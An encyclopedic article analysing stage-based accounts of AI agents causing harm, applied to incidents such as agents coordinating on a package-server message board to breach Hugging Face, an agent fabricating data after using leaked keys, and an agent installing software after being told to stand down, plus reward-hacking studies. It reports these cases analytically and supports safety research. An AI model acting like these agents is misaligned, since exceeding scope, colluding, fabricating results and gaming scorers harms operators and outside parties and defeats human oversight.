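# Stage-based accounts of how AI systems come to cause harm, and how they are tested

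## What a stage-based account claims

A stage-based account of harm from artificial intelligence (AI) treats a harmful act by an AI system as the end of an ordered series of steps. In a common version, the system meets an obstacle in its task, searches for another route, does something nobody had permitted, and keeps going after the first breach. Researchers wrote most of these accounts in 2026, after AI companies and a British government institute had published reports on systems that reached external computers during training and testing. Criminologists, computer-security analysts and psychologists of terrorism had already used stage-based accounts for human offenders, and for much the same reason, which is that someone may be able to stop the harm at an early step.

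Most of the systems concerned are AI agents. An AI agent is a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it) that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work through many steps on a task that someone has set. A run is one execution of a task by an agent, from the instruction to the end. An incident is a documented event in which an AI system caused harm or took an out-of-scope action, meaning one that its operator (the person or organisation running it) had not permitted. A documented attempt to enter a stranger's server without the operator's permission is therefore an incident, even if it fails and causes no harm.

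*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) breaks a small case from May 2026 into a sequence that starts with a failed retrieval, moves to a search for someone else's access, and ends in fabrication. During training, an OpenAI model had the task of finding earnings data for a county. When ordinary retrieval failed, it tried disposable email addresses, searched a public code-hosting site for access keys that other people had leaked, and logged in with one of them. It still got no data. It then reported nine values and said it had transcribed them from a chart on the website.

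A stage is a step in an account's ordered series, defined so that an observer can tell whether a case reached it. For example, an observer can check the log of a run to see whether a website returned no data, but nothing in the record could establish that an AI agent grew frustrated. Lemieux and Abouzeid therefore drop one criminological theory whose mechanism is negative emotion. They are also careful with reasoning traces, the text that a model writes while it works towards an answer or action, because a trace may not reflect what caused the behaviour.

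A transition is a move from one stage to the next, which only some cases make. In the county case, the most important transition is from the failed retrieval to the search for illegitimate access. The agent could instead have made a safe stop at that point, ending its work or handing over to a human rather than acting out of scope. Lemieux and Abouzeid identify this transition as the easiest place to intervene, and they note that OpenAI now rewards safe stopping in training.

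Their general account comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, who argued in 1938 that people invent their own means when a society stresses a goal more strongly than the permitted ways of reaching it. Applied to agents, the account has four elements: a goal, a blocked route, a substitute route, and then either containment or harm, depending on the means the agent used and the controls around it. A stage account therefore need not describe a sequence that always ends in harm.

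### Four claims

Anyone who writes down such a sequence may be making any of four claims about it.

1. The sequence claim: harmful cases usually show these steps in this order.
2. The necessity claim: no harm occurs without the step.
3. The risk claim: reaching the step raises the probability of harm.
4. The prevention claim: interrupting the step prevents the harm.

Two conditional probabilities help show what evidence each needs. P(H | S) is the probability of harm (H) among runs that reached the step (S), and P(S | H) is the share of harmful runs that passed through the step.

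The sequence claim concerns P(S | H), so a collection of harmful cases is enough to test it, provided that the coders fix their definitions beforehand and could have recorded a different order. Lemieux and Abouzeid work mainly at this level. They coded 18 incidents and asked whether the record matches the structure each theory describes, which they call structural correspondence and distinguish from causal support. Even at this level, they rate the match with Merton's theory as only partial. The record does not show that the blocked tasks were impossible rather than just unsolved, and for several incidents reward hacking (raising the score that training or testing assigns without doing what the score should measure) explains the behaviour at least as well.

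The necessity claim is much stronger, since it puts P(H | not S) at zero. One harmful case without the step refutes it, but confirming it is harder. Even if twenty harmful cases drawn at random all showed the step, as many as 14 per cent of harmful cases could still lack it, because such a sample would then occur about 5 per cent of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). Published incidents are not a random sample either, and Lemieux and Abouzeid say that their record cannot establish necessary or sufficient conditions.

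A stage can also be necessary by definition, in which case we learn nothing from finding it in every incident. Every incident includes harm or an out-of-scope action because that is what "incident" means, and every run starts with a goal. A related difficulty arose in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Faulty prompts had led some agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed, which looks like a clear case of a blocked route. Yet some agents took the same kind of unsanctioned action with correct prompts. Someone who claims that a blocked route is necessary could answer that those agents were stuck too because the task was hard, but then almost any demanding task would count as a blocked route.

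The risk claim requires P(H | S) to exceed P(H | not S), and harmful cases alone are not enough to estimate either probability. An investigator also needs runs that reached the step and ended without harm, and runs that never reached it. In research on drug use, *The “Gateway” hypothesis* describes how young people often moved from beer or wine to cigarettes or spirits, then to marijuana, then to other illicit drugs, and rarely reached the last step without using marijuana first. This is a sequence claim combined with something close to a necessity claim. The article also compares risks for e-cigarettes. Among young people who had never smoked, 27.5 per cent of those who used e-cigarettes in 2018 had tried a cigarette by 2019, compared with 2.4 per cent of those who had never used e-cigarettes.

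An elevenfold difference in risk is a good warning sign, but it does not show that taking the e-cigarettes away would have kept those young people from smoking. *Using Mendelian randomization to explore the gateway hypothesis* calls it equally plausible that shared risk factors explain both habits, and reports genetic correlations of 0.35 to 0.66 between different kinds of substance use. Researchers no longer accept the marijuana version of the hypothesis. Similarly, an AI agent whose training rewarded persistence might both search for other routes more often and cause harm more often, and blocking the search would leave the persistence in place.

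The prevention claim therefore depends on whether "interrupting" a step means stopping the run or removing the step. A monitor can stop a run when it reaches the step. This requires no theory of causes, and it works if harmful runs nearly always pass through the step, the monitor notices in time, and the operator can tolerate stopping some harmless runs too. An operator can also remove the step, for instance by setting only tasks that an agent can complete by permitted means. Removal helps only if the step contributes to the harm, and testing that requires an experiment that randomly assigns the change to one of two otherwise identical sets of runs. Health researchers have faced a similar problem. According to *Theory, evidence and Intervention Mapping to improve behavior nutrition and physical activity*, designers of diet and exercise programmes tailored their advice to people's "stage of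 change" based on surveys taken at a single moment, which cannot show what moves a person from one stage to the next.

Even a well-aimed interruption may only redirect the behaviour, an effect criminologists call displacement. Lemieux and Abouzeid report an example from an agent's data-retrieval task. When a protective service blocked a download, the agent fetched the same public file from another of the agency's servers.

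The four claims are ordered by how much evidence each needs, but a later claim can be true when an earlier one is false. For example, cutting an agent's internet connection would prevent many incidents, yet having a connection is useless as a warning sign if nearly all harmless runs have one too.

### Three older models

The best-known model of this form in computer security is the intrusion kill chain, which Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) of the defence company Lockheed Martin adapted from US military targeting doctrine in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. An intruder studies the target (reconnaissance), builds malicious software into a file (weaponisation), sends the file (delivery), gets its code to run (exploitation), secures a lasting foothold (installation), opens a channel for remote instructions (command and control), and only then steals or damages something (actions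 on objectives). Hutchins and colleagues explicitly make the strong claims that the intruder must pass every phase and that one successful countermeasure at any phase stops the attack.

Part of this necessity is mechanical, since code cannot run on a machine it has not reached. The model also helps with investigation as well as prevention. A defender who detects an intruder at the fifth phase can infer that the first four have happened and look for their traces. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three failed attempts by one group over seven months. The first revealed a previously unknown software flaw, the second reused that flaw with a new method of delivery, and by the third the defenders had countermeasures at several phases. They argue that failed intrusions should be studied as thoroughly as successful ones.

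The kill chain fits AI agents less closely than the shared vocabulary suggests. It assumes an outsider who has an objective from the start. An agent usually starts inside the system, with tools and access that its operator supplied, so the early phases may have no counterpart. In the county case, the out-of-scope action also came partway through an innocent task.

Crime scripts make weaker claims about order. *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (Cornish, 1994) takes the idea from cognitive scientists who had described what people know about eating in a restaurant as a script: enter, wait for a table, get the menu, order, eat, pay, leave. It divides crimes into similar scenes: preparation, entry to the setting, the wait for suitable conditions, the main act, its aftermath and the exit. Its worked example is a subway mugging. A preventive measure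 might act at any scene, and an investigator can use the list of scenes to ask about parts of the crime that an offender's own story leaves out.

Cornish argues that scripts have no fixed order, because offenders work in hostile surroundings and so improvise, take short cuts and drop or rearrange scenes. He also warns against generalising too early. A script for stealing a car to race it differs from one for stealing a car to export it, and a measure that stops the first may do nothing about the second. For AI agents, the same caution would count against using one sequence for both a fabricated statistic and a break-in. Like Hutchins and colleagues, he wants failures studied, because attempts that offenders abandoned or bungled show where a crime is difficult.

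The third model describes people over a much longer period. In *The Staircase to Terrorism* (2005), the psychologist Fathali Moghaddam placed the terrorist act at the top of a narrowing staircase with a ground floor and five floors above it. Nearly everyone stays on the ground floor, including most people who feel unjustly treated. A few climb as they come to see no fair way to improve their position, direct their anger at an outside group, adopt a terrorist organisation's morality and learn to divide the world into friends and enemies. The model shows the many who never climb more clearly than the kill chain or the crime script does, but a later review found that evidence for the transitions between floors was lacking.

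Psychologists have set different standards for how strictly steps must follow one another to count as stages. Albert Bandura's standard, as *A review of health behaviour theories* summarises it, requires that stages differ in kind, that their order never vary, and that nobody return to an earlier stage. Accounts of AI agents would fail this standard, since an agent can return to the permitted website after an attempt elsewhere. *Health marketing and behavioral change* reports a less strict test, proposed by Weinstein and colleagues in 1998, in which stages need definitions and an order, cases within a stage should face common obstacles, and the obstacles may differ between stages. This test is useful for accounts of agents because, if the same safeguard worked equally well at every point of a run, dividing the run into stages would add nothing to a measure of how long it had lasted.

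### Timelines, types, factors and degrees

A timeline resembles a stage account but records only what happened in one event and when. Investigators have published detailed timelines of the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Even an accurate timeline may imply nothing about the next event. It becomes material for a stage account when someone claims that its steps recur in other events and defines them clearly enough for others to check.

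Lemieux and Abouzeid give both a sequence and a list of eight types of departure, which include crossing a boundary to finish a task, deceiving the person who set the task, and coercing outsiders. The county case appears under two types, once for the leaked key and once for the invented figures. Both classifications are correct, but the list omits that the second departure followed the failure of the first, which someone hoping to intervene would want to know.

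Contributing factors are harder to distinguish from stages because they can also predict harm. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) name three: a motive that diverges from what humans intend, the capability to cause harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. They split these into 13 aspects, measured them with 29 sets of tests on 13 language models, and multiplied the three factor scores to get one score per model, which is high only when all three factors are present. They then ran the models through 400 simulated cases in which an agent could pursue a harmful objective. The models' scores had a linear correlation of 0.84 with their average failure rates. For individual pairs of model and scenario, the correlation was 0.57.

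Huang and colleagues' score multiplies motive, capability and evasion, so their order doesn't matter, as it would in a stage account. They measure these three factors as standing properties of a model before any run starts, whereas a stage is an event within a run. Their score could help an operator decide which model to distrust, while a stage account, if its claims hold, could help decide which of a thousand runs by the same model to look at now. The 0.84 needs some care because evasion enters both the score and the outcome. Each scenario combined one aspect of each factor, and a case counted as a failure only if the agent also evaded the monitor. The result shows that inexpensive separate tests can forecast behaviour in simulations that the same team built from the same factors, but forecasting incidents outside the laboratory would be harder.

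A scale of severity is ordered, so it can be confused with a sequence of stages. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, distinguish three degrees of loss of control, meaning situations in which humans can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, such as human extinction. The degrees depend on how many people an event affects and how badly, and on how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has started. They call the second measure "persistence", which in a stage-based account usually means that an agent carries on after its first breach.

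The degrees rank outcomes, but they do not imply that a strict loss of control must first pass through a bounded one, or that a deviation will become something worse. The county case would presumably be a deviation throughout. Elsewhere in the report, though, Stix and colleagues do make a claim about stages. They argue that society may enter a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control, and that a malfunction or misdirected aim could then trigger one. They call this state a necessary precondition for loss of control. The claim is about whole societies, and their support for it is theoretical because there are no cases of the outcome to examine.

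## Stages within an agent's work, with the Hugging Face intrusion as example

In 2026, companies published enough records of agents' work to test a stage-based account against real events. Lemieux and Abouzeid give the fullest account of the stages within an individual agent's work, which are a goal, a blocked route, a substitute route, and then containment or harm.

The step from a blocked route to a substitute comes from Merton, who distinguished five ways people respond to a goal and the permitted means of reaching it. Conformists accept both, innovators keep the goal but find their own means, ritualists give up the goal but keep to the permitted means, retreatists abandon both, and rebels replace both. A blocked route can therefore lead to several kinds of behaviour, only some of which go out of scope. Innovation is also morally neutral, since the category includes both inventors and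 swindlers.

In 1960 the sociologists Richard Cloward and Lloyd Ohlin added a condition to Merton's theory: people who cannot reach a goal lawfully turn to crime only if unlawful means are within their reach. A forger, for example, needs tools, skills and a buyer. For an agent, the equivalent might be a leaked password or a server that accepts files from anyone. Logs usually show whether such means were available. Lemieux and Abouzeid rate this condition as a full "fit" with the incidents and Merton's theory as a partial one. Merton's theory suggests giving agents solvable tasks or an approved way to abandon unsolvable ones, while Cloward and Ohlin's suggests restricting access to the unlawful means.

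At the last step, Lemieux and Abouzeid sort cases by the means the agent chose rather than the outcome, because nobody knows the outcome when it is time to intervene. They would treat a departure from the expected route as open to review if it stayed within a stated scope, if someone entitled to object could see it and stop it at the time, and if a log recorded it. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, for example, an agent invented identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, and it caused no harm only because a human maintainer refused the code.

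They then look for people who could have contained the act, using three roles from criminologists' analysis of opportunities for crime. A handler restrains the offender, as a developer restrains an agent through instructions and monitoring. A guardian protects the target, and a place manager controls the setting, such as a shared server. The analysis can become circular if "containment failed" only means that harm occurred. An investigator can avoid this by listing the controls in place before the harm and checking what each one did.

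### The intrusion, from May to July 2026

Hugging Face lost control of part of its infrastructure during a test that OpenAI was running on its own models. In each of the 898 tasks in the test, called ExploitGym, the agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its public products because it wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Each agent worked in an isolated computer called a sandbox, but the sandboxes shared an internal server from which agents could install software packages.

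The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026. An independent investigation appeared the same day, written by two staff members of METR, which measures what AI models can do, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety group.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | In a training run, an agent without internet access gets a spreadsheet task that depends on online files. It tries to reach the internet through the package server and fails. |
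| 12 May | An agent that lacks a file leaves a note on the server asking other agents for it. |
| 13 May | Other agents begin to find such notes, which grow into a message board. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server, partly with information from the board. Around this time an internal team notices both the board activity and the internet access. |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator access to the server. |
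| 27 June | An alert leads security staff to the run. They advise that it need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | Agent traffic brings the server down. OpenAI discovers the administrator-level breach, repairs and rebuilds the service, and in doing so wipes the board. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board and regain internet access. |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and posts them on the board. |
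| 11 July | Agents extract confidential data from Hugging Face's servers, then run their own code there. |
| 12 July | Agents gain administrator-level access to further parts of the infrastructure. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the remaining agents out. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it. |
| 19–21 July | A new alert starts an investigation at OpenAI, which connects its agents to the intrusion on 20 July and says so publicly the next day. |

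OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 of them used the new board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. By OpenAI's count, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

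The participation figures are based on unusually good records. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files, and around 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. To check for gaps in the transcripts, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

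### How well the four steps fit

The agents' goal was to get the flag, and their instructions allowed them to do so only through the specified flaw. Many agents could not get it that way. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw, and most of the discussion on the board concerned tasks that no OpenAI model had solved.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents found a substitute that did not involve Hugging Face. They worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without exploiting the program. If the account's third step had happened only once, the outcome would have been a worthless test result and no victim. But some agents had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym, and they wrote in their reasoning traces that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag not obtained by exploiting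 the program. OpenAI's scorer did not check the method, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

According to the traces, a mistaken belief led the agents to rule out the substitute route, just as the impossible task had ruled out the permitted one. They then looked for ways to deceive or tamper with the scorer, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. The sequence repeated more than once, as each substitute was blocked in turn. The agent that sought county earnings data in May also moved from one substitute to another before it invented its figures. A stage-based account of agents therefore has to allow for loops, and the number of times a run has repeated the sequence may matter more than whether it has met an obstacle at all.

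Some controls existed at the fourth step. OpenAI (2026) stated in a 28 July update to its first disclosure that the test environment had given the models no direct internet access. On 9 July its network controls blocked an agent's attempt to connect, but the agent got out through the package server. No monitor read the agents' reasoning during the test. Lemieux and Abouzeid report OpenAI's estimate that its present monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. They also report, citing Hugging Face's engineers, that the company's security system detected an attack from the first signals but did not raise the alert's priority or call the team on duty. In terms of the three positions, the handler was missing, the place manager had left a way out, and the guardian detected the attack but did not act on it.

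The ending fits the account less well. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including those coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some unrelated process probably killed them. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. Part of the containment was therefore probably accidental, and it came after the harm. An account that ends in either containment or harm suits cases with only one of those outcomes, but here an observer would need to record how far the harm had gone before it was stopped.

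### The same events by agent, by group and by company

The AI Incident Database's *ExploitGym* page lists the whole affair as one incident, dated 11 July 2026. Lemieux and Abouzeid also count the intrusion as one incident, because a coordinated set of agents carried it out. Either choice is reasonable for a catalogue, but a stage belongs to a particular agent, group or organisation, so the sequence of stages depends on which one the investigator follows.

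For single agents, Wijk and colleagues recorded when each one first found the message board, first wrote on it and first joined the attack. Anyone with the logs can apply these stages without judging what an agent wanted. The stages also reveal paths that the four-step account would not predict. The agent that founded the July board, which called itself PHASEONE10841, noticed early on that it could create entries on the package server and tested whether this might help it cheat. Seven hours later, it concluded in its trace that its task was impossible and then asked other agents for help. The expected order holds if "blocked" means that the task could not be done, since that was true from the start, but not if it means that the agent had reached that conclusion, since it was already searching for a substitute by then.

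Agents that arrived later hardly needed to search. Of 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90 per cent soon joined it, and a newcomer on 11 July found credentials, working tools and unfilled roles already available. Reading the board was the decisive transition for such an agent, so closing the board would have done more to prevent this than fixing the agent's task. Not every agent that understood what was happening took part, and at least one declined outright.

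Some agents also gave up their own goals. Several groups on the board needed experiments that would probably ruin the run of the agent that carried them out, for example by crashing the program it was supposed to exploit. Agents that had nearly used up their computing budget volunteered, sometimes under pressure from others. An account that follows one agent from its goal to its harmful act cannot easily explain this, because the act ended the agent's chance of reaching that goal.

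Three hours after the first message on the board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the next morning, an agent with a large budget had taken over PHASEONE10841's notes and begun to divide up the work. While active, it issued about a tenth of all assignments. Its main projects concerned the scorer, and the search for Hugging Face credentials was a side project. Early on 11 July, when about 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack, one of them showed that it could read files from Hugging Face's servers. The share taking part then rose above 90 per cent.

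Many of the agents had been stuck for days by then, so blocked tasks alone cannot explain why the attack grew when it did. The new element was a demonstration that an illegitimate means worked, which suggests that Cloward and Ohlin's condition explains the timing better than Merton's. Some of the growth may also have come from the additional agents OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July.

The group also persisted beyond its individual agents, because new agents took up a practice that others had begun. OpenAI cut off the agents' means of contact when it wiped the board in early July, but two days later agents running new tasks rebuilt it. OpenAI notes that the new agents' model had been in training while the earlier board existed.

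The third division follows OpenAI's decisions. An internal team saw the board activity and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board, and let the run continue. After the outage, the response team removed shared credentials, blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted what agents could request from the server. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of that response did not know about the board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Testing resumed on 7 July, and a new board was running within about a day.

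The agents' tasks play little part in this sequence, in which OpenAI received a signal, interpreted it narrowly, fixed a server and restarted the run. The restart is the best point to intervene, because the repair had changed nothing about what the agents were trying to do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI conceding that "some early signals" could have prompted an earlier response. OpenAI now requires responders to pause any activity that they cannot clear within 30 minutes. That rule might have forced a closer look on 27 June, although the staff concerned apparently thought they had cleared the run.

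The evidence for the company's sequence is weaker than for the other two. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. METR and Redwood give the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all of their data came from 7 July or later. OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident were outside their remit. Outsiders have therefore examined the agents' actions in some depth, but the account of the warnings OpenAI missed comes from OpenAI itself.

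### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The investigators agree on which agents were responsible but disagree about what the agents were trying to do. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Hugging Face's engineers thought the agent had tried to steal the test's reference solutions after inferring that the company held them. The software developer Willison (2026) gave the same interpretation the day after OpenAI's disclosure, when little else was public.

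Wijk and colleagues think the agents mostly wanted information about the scorer and were less interested in answers. The agents could already generate the flags, and many had concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution. The investigators had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and tag every reason given in the traces. Interest in the scorer appeared in 97, interest in solutions or in other agents' transcripts in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. Interest in the scorer was classified as the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and interest in solutions or transcripts for about 30 per cent.

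OpenAI's two publications of 26 August differ in emphasis. The technical report describes agents trying to find or steal solutions. The shorter article agrees that looking up answers was a primary driver, but adds that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag, because of what they believed the scorer required. OpenAI calls this "a failed metagame", meaning that the agents reasoned incorrectly about how the test would grade them.

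The disagreement is narrower than it looks, since everyone involved thinks the agents were trying to cheat on a test. Either motive could also lead an agent to the same files, because a stored transcript of another agent's attempt might contain an answer and might also show how the scorer had treated that attempt. The tags cannot settle the disagreement, because the investigators had no time to check them carefully. The AI agents that assigned the tags ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators found that this model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A careful human reader would also have had to infer the agents' motives from the traces alone.

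The agents' motive matters to a stage-based account because it determines which route was blocked. If they wanted answers, the obstacle was an impossible task, and OpenAI could have removed the task or rewarded agents for stopping. If they wanted to get past the scorer, the obstacle was that they misunderstood it. Correcting the misunderstanding might have prevented the intrusion, but hundreds of agents would then probably have submitted flags they had not earned, and OpenAI would have overestimated its models.

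### Whether the test was to blame

Some commentators doubt that the sequence describes anything about the agents. They argue that the agents did not "drift" but did what a badly built test led them to do, since OpenAI gave highly persistent agents tasks that nobody could solve, turned off the safeguards and left a shared server within reach. OpenAI's own analysis partly supports this. It describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the models were far less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the prompt and software that customers get.

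The account can accept most of the objection. Merton located the pressure to innovate in people's circumstances, and none of the four steps requires an agent's goals to change. A badly built test is one way a route can be blocked. But the objection is wrong if it assumes that a test permits whatever it encourages. The instructions allowed only one method. In the sample of transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked on this point, somewhere between 10 and 30, the agents often acknowledged that they were doing something unintended, and none concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. In one trace, an agent correctly stated the limit and then gave the test's faults as reasons to go on: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

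Impossible tasks are also more ordinary than the objection suggests. The agents that first tried the package server in May were filling in a spreadsheet and looking for a file about a protein. OpenAI did not intend either task to be impossible, and it says that at the scale of its training it struggles to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended. Anyone who runs many agents will sometimes give them tasks they cannot finish.

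Blaming the test can also be premature because the same facts about who did what can support different assessments. Anthropic first described three break-ins by its own models during security tests as closer to a failure of the test set-up than of the models, partly because the models had written in their traces that they were in a simulation. By September, as Lemieux and Abouzeid recount, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards the interpretation that let them continue. To measure how much the test contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion, researchers would have to give the same models solvable and unsolvable tasks under identical safeguards, and Lemieux and Abouzeid had no such comparison.

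### Twelve minutes in a university laboratory

Only one of Lemieux and Abouzeid's 18 incidents involved a system that they class as deployed, so most of their material comes from training and testing. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a smaller case from daily use. A university research group ran six agents. One handled everyday operations and had broad access to the group's computer, and another reviewed its work. The head of the group asked both about a new software tool. The operations agent recommended installing it immediately, the reviewing agent objected, and the head decided to wait. The reviewing agent told the operations agent to stand down, and the operations agent acknowledged the instruction.

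Six hours later the head forwarded a social media thread about the same tool, for discussion. The operations agent presented the tool as the answer to a configuration problem. The head replied "continué", which in his usage meant "keep talking". The agent wrote that it would install the tool "with your approval" and began in the same turn. It then took five steps:

1. It started an ordinary installation inside its project, which stopped at a request for confirmation.
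2. It ran the installation again in a form that asked for no confirmation. This added 107 components and overwrote the register of its 17 existing skills.
3. It installed software for the tool across the whole machine, successfully.
4. It tried to set up the tool's login and failed.
5. It tried to install system software as an administrator, and the machine's permissions stopped it.

At that point, twelve minutes after the conversation had begun, the head noticed and told it to stop, and it did.

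The results that Cuadros and Maiga list only partly support their claim that the failure of each step triggered the next. The ordinary installation and the login failed outright, and after each failure the agent took an action that reached further into the machine. But the machine-wide installation came after one that had gone through, though with damage, and the login attempt came after a success. Throughout, the agent never narrowed its reach or asked again for permission before extending it.

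Someone who wants to interrupt a run can use that pattern. An outside observer can't easily tell whether an agent regards its route as blocked, but a computer can detect a request for wider access and hold it until a person agrees. The case also shows why the last step should record when someone looked. The reviewing agent found and removed the machine-wide installation within about 18 hours, but it missed the 107 components and the damaged register, which a fuller examination uncovered days later.

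The four steps fit this case only loosely. Nobody had given the agent the goal of installing the tool, and no obstacle in its assigned work forced it to look elsewhere. The closest match to a blocked route was the instruction to stand down, but if a refusal counted as a blocked route, every expressly forbidden action would follow one by definition. The case is therefore better evidence about how an out-of-scope action grows than about how it begins.

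The case also bears on the complaint about badly built tests, since it involved no test, no impossible task and no other agents urging this one on. The setup was still permissive. The agent's instructions told it both to ask first when uncertain and to be resourceful before asking, and nothing on the machine enforced the stand-down. Cuadros and Maiga suggest that the general encouragement outweighed the specific refusal once the forwarded thread had made the tool prominent again. They present this as an interpretation and note that the agent's later explanation of itself may not reveal the cause. The logs showed no comparable episode in about two weeks of earlier operation with the same access. This is only weak evidence that the thread or the ambiguous reply made a difference, because the agent had already wanted to install the tool before the thread arrived.

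## Slower sequences in training, long conversations and organisations

The laboratory agent took its five steps in twelve minutes, and the attack on Hugging Face was over within days. Researchers have proposed similar sequences that unfold more slowly. A model's behaviour may worsen during training, a chatbot's replies may deteriorate during a long conversation, and an organisation may relax its standards over years. These sequences are harder to observe because a single log rarely covers them from beginning to end. Depending on the sequence, the developer who trains the model, the company that runs the chatbot, or a regulator may be the one able to intervene.

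### From small exploits to worse conduct in training

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. They give a model tasks, score its attempts automatically, and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. If the model finds a dishonest way to raise its score, training reinforces that too. On the stage-based account, this reward hacking starts small, spreads to more serious exploits, and eventually leads to misconduct that earns no reward.

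In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models that learn mild exploits go on to more serious ones. They gave a model a series of tasks in which it could cheat, first by flattering users' political opinions, later by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete, and finally by rewriting the code that calculated its own reward. Training on the early tasks made models exploit the later ones more often. After training on all the earlier tasks, the model sometimes rewrote its reward code without having been trained to do so, though in well under 1 per cent of attempts. Training it to stop the early exploits made this tampering rarer but did not eliminate it. An early step can therefore raise the risk of a later one and still be a poor place to intervene once the model has taken it. However, the researchers chose the order of the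 tasks, so the experiment cannot show that models learn exploits in that order during ordinary training.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested whether a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks also misbehaves elsewhere. They first told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its instructions or in invented articles added to its training text. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, where those ways of cheating worked. After the model learned to cheat, it reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims in other tests. When given work on detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage it about 12 per cent of the time. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct emergent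 misalignment.

When MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable, it cheated but did not go on to wider misconduct. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. The result complicates the stage-based account because models cheated whether or not they were told this, but only those that were not told went further. A plausible explanation is that cheating leads to wider misconduct when the model also learns that it is doing something forbidden.

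Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the experiment exactly, because the company's models and training tasks are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, copied the procedure with four openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models learned to cheat in most of the set-ups, but the wider misconduct was inconsistent. It was measured as the average rate of misconduct across six tests. The worst models that had learned of the exploits from their instructions scored between 4.0 and 6.4 per cent, while one model that had learned of them from invented documents reached 12.8 per cent.

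A single test accounts for most of that 12.8 per cent. In this test, the model assists a trading firm and learns that the board will expand its role if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. The model fabricated evidence against a colleague in 65 per cent of trials. Its average over the other five tests was about 2.4 per cent, which looks more like susceptibility to one kind of incentive than general misconduct. Two of the four models also scored worse after training on the documents alone, so some of their misconduct came before reinforcement learning, the step that is supposed to lead to it.

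In *Shallow Beliefs*, a replication at Redwood Research, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 programming problems with faulty tests that honest solutions would fail, deliberately creating the kind of blocked route that Lemieux and Abouzeid describe. Misconduct on unrelated tests rose at about the time the models learned to cheat. It did not rise in models that never learned to cheat, and inoculation prompting kept it close to the level in those models. Golechha and colleagues had seen no measurable benefit from inoculation, perhaps because their models showed less misconduct to prevent.

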